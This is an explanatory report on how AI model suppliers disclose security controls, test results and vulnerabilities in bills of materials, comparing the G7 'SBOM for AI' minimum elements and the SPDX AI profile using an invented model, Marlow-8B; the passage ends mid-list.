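# Disclosure of security controls in AI model supply-chain documentation

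## What a supplier can report about a model's security

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of a machine learning model's files, its training data, the software around it and the models it was derived from. It can also describe the model's security, such as how the supplier protects the files, how the model performed when testers attacked it, and which weaknesses remain unfixed. The supplier, meaning whoever provides the model to others, usually decides how much of this to fill in. Buyers care about this information because most never see the model being made, and often the supplier didn't see the whole process either.

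### From base model to product

Suppose a laboratory trains a general-purpose language model, the base model, and uploads its weights (the numbers learned in training) to Hugging Face, a site that hosts model files. A software firm downloads the weights, trains the model further on records of customer calls, and uploads this fine-tuned version. Another firm builds the fine-tuned version into a help-desk product and sells it to a bank. The laboratory and both firms are suppliers, but the bank deals only with the last firm. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, calls the parties in such a chain producers, distributors and consumers, and notes that a firm in the middle is both a consumer and a producer.

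These chains are short but they start from few places. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 109,211 models and found that about 90% of them descend from just 161 base models. Of the base models in the data, 42.8% were themselves fine-tuned from something else. A flaw in one popular model can therefore turn up in thousands of others, if it survives the extra training. Following the chain backwards is harder. Of 1,922,385 Hugging Face models that *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted, 29.6% name a base model and 7.1% name their training datasets. (Some of the rest have no base model to name, so the first figure isn't a measure of concealment.)

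Commercial products have the same gap. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, launched Composer 2 without mentioning that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), this came out only after Kimi employees looked into the model, and a Cursor co-founder called the omission "a miss". Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) does name the base model and describes the further training. But a customer who had only the launch announcement would have had no reason to suspect that a new attack on Kimi K2.5 might also work on Composer 2.

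### SBOMs, AIBOMs and model cards

A software bill of materials (SBOM), the oldest of the three records relevant here, lists the components in a piece of software and how they depend on each other. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with 17 partner organisations, sets out 17 data fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, such as who made it, when, and with which tool. The other eight describe each component by name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, dependencies, hash value and hash algorithm.

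Such a list helps an organisation respond quickly when a vulnerability is found. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) gives the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability disclosed in December 2021 that was present as a hidden dependency in more than 10 million software projects. Organisations with good SBOMs could search them for the affected component, while those without had to look for it in the software itself. However, none of CISA's 17 fields describes a defence or an attack test.

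An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the SBOM to models, datasets and facts about them. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) calls it an "SBOM for AI" in its list of minimum elements and treats it as an addition to the ordinary SBOM. The two main SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, both have AI extensions. For the bank's help-desk product, an SBOM would list the web framework and the library that loads the model. An AIBOM would add the fine-tuned model, its base model and the datasets used for each.

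*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card as a one- to two-page document, written for human readers, that records what a model is for and how well it performs, especially across different groups of people. None of the template's nine sections is about security. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) finds that the template covers security only indirectly, through the risks and harms under "ethical considerations". It proposes a tenth section covering risk analysis, protection of the training data, hardening of the model, defences against theft, and security testing.

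Two studies of model cards differ on how well the cards cover security, probably because they measure different things. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found safety-specific fields in 75.2%. Information security was the most common category of safety keyword, appearing for 288 models. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) found that model cards rarely explain developers' security measures, although guidelines often ask for this. A keyword count includes any card that mentions security, and Chae and colleagues criticise safety sections full of general disclaimers with no test protocol behind them. The finding from *Model Cards Revisited* is more relevant to a buyer who wants to know which defences a model has.

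Readers of model cards also have to trust the supplier. Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) point out in *TAIBOM* that suppliers write the cards themselves and that nothing in a card lets a reader check the model's files against it. Putting a card's claims in machine-readable fields makes them easier to search but no more likely to be true.

### Five kinds of security attribute

A security attribute is any reportable fact that bears on a model's security. Sorting these facts into five kinds is useful because a buyer can check some far more easily than others.

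File integrity is the easiest property to check. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short, 256-bit value that changes if anyone alters the file. The supplier publishes this value, and the recipient recomputes it from the download to see whether the two match. However, an intruder at the hosting site could replace both the file and its published hash. A digital signature guards against this. The supplier signs with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. A model consists of many files, so the supplier can sign a single list of their hashes, using the format that *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes. Fine-tuning produces new files, which need a new signature. The Coalition for Secure AI stresses that a valid signature does not guarantee that the model resists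 attack.

Controls in place are the measures that protect the model or the system around it, such as encryption, access limits, input filters and adversarial training (training the model on inputs designed to make it fail, so that it resists them). Suppliers usually report only that a control exists. For example, an outsider usually can't tell whether "adversarially trained" describes an afternoon of work or months of it.

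Test results fill part of that gap. For a result to be useful, the supplier must also report the attacks used, the number of attempts, what counted as a success, and which defences were running. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two OpenAI models with downloadable weights, gives one example. OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model the way an attacker might, to see how dangerous it could become in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. It also compared the altered model with other open models on biology evaluations, and reported that on most of them at least one existing model already came close. A supplier that reports one kind of security work well may not report another. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), which reviewed the documents for ten popular model families, credits gpt-oss with a dedicated paper on tampering tests but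 found no mention of training to resist tampering.

A supplier can report the certificates it holds and the standards it meets. These involve an outside party, but often one that assessed something other than the model's security. For example, a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, shows that an auditor examined how an organisation runs its security. The organisation's model could still have no effective defence against attacks.

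The last kind is known weaknesses and a contact for reporting new ones. For ordinary software, known weaknesses are usually listed in a public vulnerability database. A supplier can add a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement to declare whether a known vulnerability affects a given product. If a library has a flaw in a function that the product never calls, customers who read the statement can avoid an unnecessary urgent repair. Many organisations publish their contact details in a file called security.txt on their website. This information goes out of date faster than the rest. A list that was complete on release day can be wrong a week later, so a link to a maintained page is often better than a fixed list in the record.

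### Controls that travel with the weights

Many suppliers offer the same model both as downloadable weights and as a service they host. The two can differ greatly in how well they are defended.

Adversarial training changes a model's weights, so everyone who downloads them gets whatever resistance it produced. A filter that screens users' text before it reaches the model is a separate program, so it protects customers of the hosted service but not people who download the weights. The same is true of user authentication and limits on how many queries a user may send, both of which Appel would have suppliers document. OpenAI warns in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* that some developers will have to add their own safeguards to match the protections built into its hosted products.

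A record that lists "prompt-injection filter" among a model's controls may be accurate but still mislead readers if it doesn't say where the filter runs, because the filter may not be passed on with the model. (Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions.) Even a control that is passed on may not last, because the next firm in the supply chain can fine-tune the model and weaken its resistance without noticing. Only a new test of the fine-tuned version would show whether the resistance remains.

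### Four meanings of "required"

Discussions of these records use "required" in at least four ways. Take a field for the results of attack tests.

In the strictest technical sense, a field is mandatory if a file is invalid without it. The format's schema formally describes what a file must contain, and a checking program rejects any file that lacks a mandatory field.

A profile, which is a set of extra rules added to a format, can also make a field necessary. A file without that field still opens and passes the format's own check, but it does not conform to the profile. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI (2024), publishes a guideline of this kind that classifies SBOM fields as required, additional or optional. Version 2.0.0 made the actual filename a required field and moved the hash of the source code from additional to optional. Files that work but fall short of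 a stated baseline are very common. In one study of 186 open-source projects, reviewed by Zhang and colleagues, only 7% of the SBOM files contained every field on the US government's 2021 minimum list.

Guidance may recommend the field. The word "minimum" in the titles of the G7 list and the CISA document causes confusion, because neither is binding. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group describes its elements as "not mandatory", and CISA says its document creates no new requirements. CISA also gives the helpful advice that whoever writes the SBOM should mark missing information as either unknown or withheld, so that readers can tell which it is.

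Finally, a law or contract may require the information. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) sees some overlap between the G7 list and the documents the EU's AI Act requires from providers of high-risk systems. A large customer can also require the field in a purchase contract.

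A contract can require a field that the format does not, and a format can require one that no law mentions. Here, a field is optional if a supplier can leave it out without making the file invalid or breaking a profile, so a field that guidance merely recommends is still optional.

### An invented example: Marlow-8B

Marlow-8B is an invented language model, used here to compare the standards on the same facts. Its supplier, an invented company called Marlow, offers the weights for download and also runs the model as a hosted service.

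| | Fact | Kind of attribute | Does it apply to someone who downloads the weights? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The weights have a SHA-256 hash and a signature | Integrity of files | Yes |
| 2 | Marlow stores the weights encrypted, with access by role | Control | No, this protects Marlow's own copies |
| 3 | The model had adversarial training | Control | Yes, unless later training undoes it |
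| 4 | A prompt-injection filter runs in the hosted service but does not ship with the weights | Control | No |
| 5 | In testing, 30 of 500 injection attempts succeeded (6%) | Test result | Depends on whether the filter was on |
| 6 | The library that loads the model has one unpatched vulnerability | Known weakness | Yes, if they use the same library |

Marlow has no certificate to report, and the six facts include no contact for reporting weaknesses.

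The encryption in fact 2 has some use even though anyone can download the weights, because the access rules make it harder for an insider to tamper with the master copy before Marlow signs it. It does not protect a copy on somebody else's server.

The 6% figure needs the most careful interpretation. If the 500 attempts were a random sample of the attacks that matter, the true rate would probably be between about 4% and 8%. But real attackers don't choose attacks at random, and they can try again. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about a 71% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.94²⁰). The figure also doesn't show whether the filter was running during the test. If it was, the 6% applies to the hosted service, and the downloaded model might do much worse. A record that includes the rate but has no field for test conditions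 would omit this information.

The vulnerability in fact 6 is in the loading library, not in the weights. An ordinary SBOM can identify that library without an AI extension, which can lead a customer to the vulnerability. The vulnerability also affects firms that use the library for another model, but may not affect a firm that loads Marlow-8B with different software.

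## The G7 agencies' list of minimum elements

On 12 May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published *SBOM for AI: Minimum Elements*, a list of 50 pieces of information that they consider reasonable to expect in an AIBOM. Four of these make up a separate security group. The list is voluntary, and the main security element is worded so broadly that a supplier could satisfy it with two words.

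### From vision paper to list

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group consists of the heads of the member countries' cybersecurity agencies, or people in similar roles. It first met in Rome in May 2024. The news site Decode39 traces the AI bill of materials to the group's early work on AI security. In Ottawa in May 2025, the members endorsed a "Food for Thought" paper on the idea. The public version, the group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), came out that June.

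The vision paper outlined topics, which the group called clusters, and left the details for later. In *Minimum Elements*, a proposal for the SBOM-scoring tool sbomqs, a developer tried to match each topic to a field in the CycloneDX format. Datasets and licences had obvious places, but the closest match the developer found for "guardrails", listed under "Safety and Security", was a link of type "other" to an outside document.

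Experts from the member agencies filled in the clusters between August 2025 and February 2026. Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) and Germany's BSI led the work. The agencies of France (ANSSI), Canada (CSE), the United States (CISA), the United Kingdom (NCSC) and Japan (NCO) co-wrote the list, in collaboration with the European Commission. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says the experts agreed the contents by consensus, in virtual and hybrid meetings, and that they adjusted some clusters, added some and removed others. "Safety and Security" became "Security Properties". ANSSI's *G7* (2026), a notice on the group's plenary meeting of 27 May, describes the list as "negotiated" by the Italian and German agencies. Negotiation may partly explain the broad wording, since seven agencies and the Commission can agree on the phrase "security controls" more easily than on which controls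 it covers.

Meanwhile, the AIBOM Tiger Team, an open working group of companies, researchers and officials, was aiming for a list one-fifth as long as the G7's final one. Its minutes, *SBOM for AI (AIBOM) Tiger Team working group*, record a plan from July 2025 to publish the ten most important fields. One suggested method was to identify the fields each practical use of an AIBOM needs and keep the ones that recur. At the same meeting, Allan Friedman, who led CISA's SBOM work until that month, offered the G7 vision paper as a short definition of an AIBOM.

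### Seven clusters, fifty elements

| Cluster | Elements | What they describe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metadata | 10 | The AIBOM itself: its author, version, signature, date and the tool that made it |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole AI system: its components, data flows and intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model: its name, producer, hash, training, licence and known limits |
| Datasets properties | 10 | Each dataset: its origin, content, sensitivity and licence |
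| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security properties | 4 | Controls, certificates, a security contact and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics and operational performance |

The G7 tables contain 50 elements, although *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) gives the total as 48. These elements supplement the ordinary SBOM, for which CISA and its partners updated their minimum list in July 2026. The working group treats every cluster except metadata as equally important, and it doesn't rank the elements inside them.

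The definitions vary a lot in precision. Each security element is defined in a sentence or two, while other elements have specific formatting rules. The date of an AIBOM should follow RFC 9557, an internet standard for timestamps, and names should appear in full, without acronyms. These rules mostly cover information that ordinary SBOMs already contain, and people have had years to settle the details of those.

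### The four security elements

Under "security controls", a supplier describes the general and AI-specific cybersecurity controls it has implemented. It may also link to the framework or guideline it followed. The working group gives these examples:

- General controls: encryption; data minimisation (keeping no more data than necessary); differential privacy (adding random noise so that results reveal little about any one person); access controls; API authentication, which checks who is calling the service; input/output anomaly detection and filters; physical controls; technical controls; system-level controls such as role-based access; administrative measures; and references to the security guidelines applied.
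- AI-specific controls: adversarial robustness training; prompt-injection controls and tools for language models and agents; input/output filters; and data-level controls for curating training data.

The examples overlap. Filters appear in both lists, and role-based access is one kind of access control. "Technical controls" covers most of the other items, so a reader would learn almost nothing from seeing it listed in an AIBOM.

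The "security compliance" element is for cybersecurity standards and certifications that relate to the model or system, if the producer has any. The working group's examples include certification schemes, standards and frameworks. These provide two different kinds of evidence, because a certificate involves an outside body, while a supplier can declare by itself that it follows a framework. The element has no separate place for who did the assessment, what they assessed or when the certificate expires. Marlow has nothing to report here, but if it leaves the element blank, a reader can't tell whether it has no certificate or just didn't mention one.

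The "Cybersecurity policy information" element holds only a link to documentation about the producer's security.txt contact file. A supplier with an internal security policy but no such file would have nothing obvious to enter. This is the easiest of the four elements to fill in and to check, because a reader can open the link.

"Vulnerability referencing" also holds a link, to a database or repository with information on whether known vulnerabilities in the model or system are exploitable. Its stated purpose is to help users decide whether to deploy a model with a known risk. A link goes out of date less quickly than a fixed list, but a customer who reads the AIBOM a year later depends on the supplier having maintained the page. Suppliers can record weaknesses of the model itself in the "model description" element of the models cluster, which covers known weaknesses and limitations.

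### Hashes and test results

File integrity is one of two kinds of security attribute that the list places outside the security cluster. It belongs with the models, where the supplier gives a hash value and, in a separate element, the algorithm that produced it. The algorithm should be one that an authority such as the US standards agency NIST has approved, and its name should come from a registry that the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority maintains. Whoever writes the AIBOM should mark the hash value as unknown if they have no access to the file.

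That is far more exact than anything in the security cluster, but the wording fits ordinary software better than models. It refers to hashing an "executable" component, whereas weights are usually data that another program loads. The working group's example allows a hash of the weights, the model file or another related file. A supplier whose model comes in 30 files could therefore fill in the element by hashing only one of them.

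Test results go under "security metrics", in the same cluster as system uptime and response times. The element covers the security of the models or the whole system, and its only example is robustness, meaning resistance to manipulation by third parties. The working group doesn't tell suppliers to report the test conditions, and it provides no way to connect a result to the control being tested. So a supplier can list a filter in one cluster and a robustness score in another, and the reader has to guess whether they are related.

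### What "security controls" leaves open

Suppose the bank from the earlier example collects AIBOMs from 40 suppliers and wants to know which products have a defence against prompt injection.

The bank's first problem would be the lack of a common format. The working group placed implementation details outside the scope of its document, and Friedman and Leiserson call the "security controls" element open-ended. One supplier might fill it in with a paragraph, another with a list, and another with only a link to a PDF. Software can't compare these reliably. Even if every supplier wrote a list, they could use different words for the same thing. A search for "prompt injection" would miss a supplier that wrote "input/output filter", although both phrases are among the working group's own examples and could describe the same program.

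The working group could have reduced this problem by naming one catalogue of controls and asking suppliers to use its terms, as it did with IANA's names for hash algorithms. Suppliers may link to a framework, but each can choose its own, so somebody at the bank has to read all 40 entries. A reasonable argument for leaving the choice open is that the same element has to work for both a spam classifier and a language-model agent, and a fixed vocabulary would need updating as new attacks appear.

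The scope of the security cluster is harder to determine from the text. It covers measures that apply to "AI models and systems", but suppliers don't have to say which of the two each control protects. Some of the examples, such as physical controls and administrative measures, may protect the company that makes the model or product, rather than protecting either directly. *G7 SBOM for AI* (2026), a machine-readable version of the list by the outside project OpenRegTech, narrows the element by defining security controls as those implemented "on the AI system". It gives access controls, encryption and audit logging as examples. A tool built from that definition could easily leave out adversarial training, which changes the model.

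This is worse for the bank because any of the three suppliers behind its help-desk product might have added a control. The G7 list allows several names under "model producer", including firms that only fine-tuned the model, but its "security controls" entry has no place to record who implemented each control. The firm that sells the product could copy a claim about adversarial training from the laboratory's documents without knowing whether the model still resisted attacks after fine-tuning.

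A supplier doesn't have to report how strong a control is or prove that it works. "Adversarial robustness training" is a complete answer whether the training stopped most attacks or hardly any. The AIBOM can carry its author's digital signature, which could help in a later dispute over what the supplier claimed but doesn't show that the claim was true.

### Marlow-8B under the G7 list

All six facts about the example model fit somewhere, with one partial exception.

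| | Fact | Element | What a reader might still not know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | SHA-256 hash and signature | Model hash value and model hash algorithm; no element for the signature | Which files the hash covers |
| 2 | Encrypted storage, access by role | Security controls | That this protects only Marlow's copies |
| 3 | Adversarial training | Security controls, or model training properties | Which attacks the training covered, and how well it worked |
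| 4 | Prompt-injection filter | Security controls | That it runs only in the hosted service |
| 5 | 30 of 500 injection attempts succeeded | Security metrics | Which attacks the testers used, and whether the filter was on |
| 6 | Unpatched vulnerability in the loading library | Infrastructure software for the library; vulnerability referencing for the flaw | Whether the flaw matters in practice, unless the linked page covers it |

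The exception is the signature on the weights, because the list's only signature element is for the AIBOM itself. Marlow could link to its model signature under "model external references". If it writes the AIBOM itself, it could also include the hash of the weights before signing, so that the AIBOM's signature protects the hash too. This works less well if another firm writes and signs the AIBOM, because the customer then has to trust that firm to have copied the hash from the right file.

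For the three controls, Marlow might write this under "security controls":

> Encryption, access controls, adversarial robustness training, prompt injection controls.

Or it might write this:

> Encryption and role-based access protect Marlow's stored weights but not downloaded copies. The released weights include the effects of adversarial training, which further training may weaken. The prompt-injection filter runs only on the hosted service and is not supplied with the weights. Injection test results are listed under security metrics.

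Both entries satisfy the element because they describe controls that Marlow has implemented, which is all it calls for. The words "technical controls", which Marlow could copy from the working group's examples, would also satisfy it.

A firm that plans to download Marlow-8B and build a product on it might conclude from the short entry that the model comes with a defence against prompt injection. From the longer entry, the firm would learn that it has to supply its own filter. Marlow can write the longer entry without new tests because it already knows where its filter runs. Neither entry shows how well the controls work.

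Marlow could likewise report the test result under "security metrics" as either "30 of 500 injection attempts succeeded" or "robustness: 94%". Both describe the same test, but a reader can work out how uncertain the figure is only from the first.

### A minimum that is not mandatory

The working group suggests that an AIBOM should include its minimum elements, but states that they are "not mandatory" and create no requirements, standards or legislation. The two statements are compatible if "minimum" means the least that the experts recommend to people who choose to write an AIBOM. The group adds that laws or standards in some member countries may already cover certain elements, or may do so soon. A binding list could have conflicted with those. The group also expects some industries and countries to need more than the 50 elements.

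The group sets no test of conformance and no smaller core of elements that every AIBOM must contain, so an AIBOM with 12 of the elements and an empty security cluster is still an AIBOM. All four security elements are therefore optional under the definition used here.

CISA repeated in its announcement that the elements are neither exhaustive nor mandatory, but other descriptions of the list could easily give readers a different impression. A day later ANSSI, which also helped write the list, congratulated its Italian and German colleagues in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) on adopting the "minimum requirements" for an AI SBOM. The machine-readable OpenRegTech version goes further and labels elements such as the AIBOM's author and timestamp as requirements.

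Friedman thinks the document's title is wrong. In CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*, he called the document a great piece of work but said it lists potential elements: "These aren't the minimum elements." Dmitry Raidman, co-founder of the security company Cybeats, said in the same article that there had been no baseline before and now there was a clear one. The two seem to have different uses in mind. Raidman is right that the list fills a gap for buyers who use its 50 elements as a checklist of questions. Friedman has the better argument when a buyer wants to reject an AIBOM for falling below the G7 minimum, because the G7 group never set one.

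A customer can still make the elements binding by writing them into a contract. Morgan Lewis expects them to appear in procurement rules, customers' security requirements and insurance questionnaires, and thinks they may affect the standard of care expected of companies. But if a contract required "all G7 minimum elements" without defining them more precisely, Marlow's short entry would satisfy it.

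### Why autonomy is missing

The working group considered adding an element for how much an AI system decides or does by itself. It recognised that this information matters for security, particularly with AI agents, because it would help a reader judge how much damage a compromised system could do. For example, one help-desk product built on Marlow-8B might draft replies for a human to check, while another might issue refunds itself. A 6% success rate for injection attempts would be a nuisance in the first product but could be expensive in the second.

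The group nevertheless decided against a separate element for autonomy, reasoning that countries may deal with it in different ways, including through safety requirements. That reason concerns who regulates autonomy, and the information would be no less useful to buyers. The group itself said that the element might be useful in future. For now, readers can get some of this information from "system data flow", where suppliers can list the outside services that a system calls and the protocols that its agents use to communicate. Unlike the G7 definition, the OpenRegTech version includes "autonomy level" among a model's properties.

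ANSSI expects the agencies to adapt the list as AI develops. The United States takes over the presidency of the working group for 2027 (European Commission, 2026), so any revision may happen under different leadership.

### Not sufficient by itself

The authors also say that an AIBOM alone is "not sufficient" to improve supply-chain security, and that organisations need to connect it to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories. For example, the AIBOM lists the name and version of Marlow's loading library, but it doesn't alert the customer that this version is vulnerable. Someone has to run a scanner, which compares the entry with a database of known vulnerabilities and alerts the customer to the match.

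This works because software can match names, versions and hashes automatically. It can't check most of what a supplier might write under "security controls", because no scanner can determine from the entry "prompt injection controls" whether the model is well protected. Connecting the AIBOM to more tools would therefore do little for the security element that most needs checking, unless there were first an agreed format for it.

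### First reactions

Most of the specialists reporters asked in May 2026 welcomed the list but named something it lacked. Raidman estimated that it covers 80 to 90% of what is needed but said it doesn't deal adequately with runtime, when the system is in operation. This matters for a control like Marlow's filter, which the company could switch off or replace without changing the weights. Daniel Bardenstein, chief executive of Manifest Cyber, called the list a strong step but worried about how easily organisations could implement it. Both men had helped lead the open working group that wanted ten fields and have built AIBOM generators, so they had experience of the difficulties and a commercial interest in AIBOMs being adopted.

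Friedman's other objection, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, was that many of the clusters are hard to measure, or even to define in a way that works across organisations, although he liked many of them. In SecurityWeek's *G7 Countries Release AI SBOM Guidance*, Nigel Douglas of the software supply-chain firm Cloudsmith credited the G7 agencies with admitting this themselves, but their document contains no such admission.

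Douglas's more useful point was that documentation written after the fact can't reconstruct where something came from. The same applies to security tests. If Marlow's testers didn't note whether the filter was running during the 500 attempts, adding a field to an AIBOM later won't recover that information, and Marlow would have to rerun the test.

In CSO Online's *CISA’s AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said that minimum elements show buyers what the vendor says exists but do not prove that every control works. For higher-risk uses, he recommended that buyers ask for more evidence, including the results of attack tests and prompt-injection testing, and documents on the system's security architecture. Sakshi Grover of the research firm IDC suggested that buyers also ask where the vendor's responsibility ends and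 the customer's begins. A buyer who asked Marlow this would learn about the filter even if Marlow had given only its short entry for the G7 element.

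## SPDX and its AI profile

The G7 agencies left the choice of file format open. One of the two main formats, SPDX (System Package Data Exchange), has had fields for AI models since 2024. It has dedicated fields for file hashes and known vulnerabilities but none for security controls such as input filters. A model's record is also valid even if the supplier leaves out every security attribute.

### Maintainers and versions

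SPDX is a Linux Foundation project with open working groups. It first covered ordinary software, and an earlier version became the international standard ISO/IEC 5962 in 2021. The AI working group started the same year. Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025), some of whom were members of the group, report in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* that 92 people took part in its 82 meetings up to May 2024, though only 20 attended more than six. The group considered 103 candidate fields and kept 36 for models and datasets, which came out with SPDX 3.0 in April 2024. OMG, a standards body that contributed to version 3, published its own edition as *System Package Data Exchange (SPDX)* (2025). Version 3.0 is at the draft stage at ISO (2026).

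The current version of SPDX is 3.0.1. On 26 January, SPDX (2026) announced the first release candidate for version 3.1, intended only for testing, and warned that some features might change or be removed before the final release. SPDX's *News & Announcements* page listed no final release as of 9 September 2026.

Version 3.1 changes the AI profile, but probably not in a way that matters much for disclosing security controls. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026), a set of slides by the co-chair of the AI and dataset group, lists three improvements to existing profiles: more consistent field names, better descriptions, and more information on provenance and regulation. None of these is a field for security controls. A separate profile for security controls is on the roadmap for the second release candidate.

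### Profiles and cardinality

SPDX version 3 has nine profiles: Core, Software, Security, Licensing, Dataset, AI, Build, Lite and Extension. Each covers one subject, and only Core is mandatory. Under the specification, a tool can conform to the AI profile without supporting the Security profile. A customer's software might therefore read a model's record correctly but be unable to use the vulnerability data in the same file.

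The specification sets each field's cardinality, which is the minimum and maximum number of times it can appear. A field with a minCount of 1 must appear at least once, while one with a minCount of 0 is optional. A maxCount of 1 allows a single entry, and an asterisk means no upper limit. For example, "limitation" has a minCount of 0 and a maxCount of 1, so a supplier can describe a model's limitations in one piece of text or leave the field out.

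These numbers apply separately at each level of a record. Any item in an SPDX file can have zero or more hashes, but a supplier who includes a hash must give both its value and the algorithm, because each has a minCount of 1 inside the hash record.

A file in JSON-LD, the most readable of the SPDX encodings, must pass a structural check of required elements, data types and permitted values, and a semantic check of the relationships between elements.

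### What an AI package must contain

An AI package is the SPDX record for a trained model or an AI application. Rajbahadur and colleagues count 20 fields in the AI profile, five of them required. nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, an outside guide to these fields, lists the same five. The other requirements come from the Core profile and the conformance conditions on SPDX's *AI* page.

| What the record needs | When the rule applies |
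| --- | --- |
| An identifier, plus who created the record, when, and under which SPDX version | To every element in an SPDX file |
| Supplier, download location, version, primary purpose and release time | To every AI package |
| Exactly one declared licence and one concluded licence | To files that conform to the AI profile |

The declared licence is the one the supplier states, and the concluded licence is the one the record's author believes applies. A file can list the profiles it conforms to, and if it lists none, readers should assume it conforms only to Core. A supplier could therefore include an AI package without claiming conformance to the AI profile, and leave out the licence relationships.

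The five required fields do not cover security controls, attack tests, hashes or known weaknesses. None of them is specific to AI, since all five come from the Core and Software profiles. The 15 fields that the AI profile adds, such as those for training and limitations, are optional (they have a minCount of 0). A record for a spreadsheet program could contain the same required information as a record for Marlow-8B, apart from the word "model" under primary purpose.

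The SPDX AI Working Group's home page shows a "minimal example" for a model that classifies the sentiment of texts. It includes the model's energy use and an accuracy score, but omits several items on this short list: the supplier, the release time and both licence relationships. The example is meant to show the syntax, but a supplier who copied it would produce an incomplete record.

### The fields closest to security

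SPDX's *safetyRiskAssessment* page describes a field for safety risk, not security. The field holds a risk category, from low to serious, taken from a European Union method that helps authorities assess the safety of products in general. The page warns that these categories differ from those proposed for the EU's AI Act.

A product's safety category doesn't measure how well the product resists attack. The bank's help-desk assistant could count as low risk because it is unlikely to injure anyone, yet be very easy to manipulate. A well-defended model that controls factory machinery could be in a much higher category. A buyer who treated "low" as a security rating would seriously misjudge the assistant.

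"metric" is more useful. A supplier enters the name of a measurement and its value, and nd-crane includes robustness among the qualities that it can cover. The name is free text, so "injection success rate" and "robustness score" are equally acceptable. The value is optional, which means that a supplier can name a test and leave out the result. There is also nowhere inside the entry to record the attacks used or the defences running at the time, except in the wording of the name or value. (A separate relationship, "testedOn", can link the model to a dataset used in testing.)

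"metricDecisionThreshold" holds the cut-off used to calculate a metric, though it is easy to mistake for a pass mark. Suppose an automatic grader scored each of the 500 attacks on Marlow-8B from 0 to 1, and the testers counted any score above 0.8 as a successful attack. Marlow would enter 0.8 here. The number would help a reader interpret the 6% success rate, but it would not be a limit the model had to stay under.

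Suppliers use "standardCompliance" to name standards that the software meets, including unpublished ones. Marlow could enter ISO/IEC 27001 if it had the certificate, or the name of an unpublished internal policy. As in the G7 list, nothing shows whether an outside auditor confirmed compliance or the supplier only declared it.

The "limitation" field is free text and probably the best place to warn users about a missing defence. But the nd-crane guide notes that an entry may not be exhaustive, so buyers can't assume the supplier has listed every weakness.

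The "useSensitivePersonalInformation" field records whether training or using the model involves sensitive personal data. The possible values are yes, no and no assertion. If the firm that fine-tuned a model on customer calls answered "yes", the bank would learn that the model might contain data worth stealing, but not what measures, if any, protect that data from leaking.

The AI profile also has a field, "autonomyType", that the G7 agencies decided against. It shows whether a human is involved in the system's decisions or the system is fully automatic, but not which actions the system can take.

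### The Security profile

Most of SPDX's structured security information is in the Security profile, which is about vulnerabilities. A supplier or researcher can record a vulnerability, link it to the affected component and assess it. According to SPDX's own overview, the profile supports several kinds of assessment:

- CVSS, a severity score from 0 to 10.
- EPSS, an estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit the vulnerability soon.
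- Entries in catalogues of vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited.
- SSVC, a set of questions for deciding how urgently to act.
- VEX statements, which give a product's status as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation.

This is far more precise than the G7 element, which holds only a link. Version 2 of SPDX also allowed only links to vulnerability data, as goneall explains in *Capturing Software Vulnerability Data in SPDX 3.0*. Version 3 lets suppliers link to the data or embed it. Linking still has an advantage for data that changes often, according to SPDX's guidance on security information.

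The profile suits flaws in software better than weaknesses in a model. A flaw in Marlow's loading library can have a public identifier, an affected version and eventually a fixed one. The model's 6% failure rate against prompt injection has no obvious equivalent of a fixed version. Marlow could still record it as a vulnerability, since the record doesn't need a public identifier, but a scanner that compares components with a database of known vulnerabilities wouldn't find a match.

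The AI profile does not cover security controls. A VEX statement may mark a product "not affected" because a defence blocks the attack. But a defence that isn't tied to a listed vulnerability, such as a general prompt-injection filter, has no record of its own.

### Hashes, links and extensions

Every element has a field called "verifiedUsing", which a supplier uses to attach a hash. This solves one problem with the G7 list, because a model with 30 weight files can have 30 file records, each with its own hash, and a reader can see exactly what each hash covers. A supplier can still hash one file and leave out the others.

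SPDX also has labelled links to outside documents. SPDX's *ExternalRefType* page lists 46 labels, including several for kinds of evidence that the AI profile has no fields for:

- "securityPenTestReport", for the report of a penetration test, in which testers attack the product.
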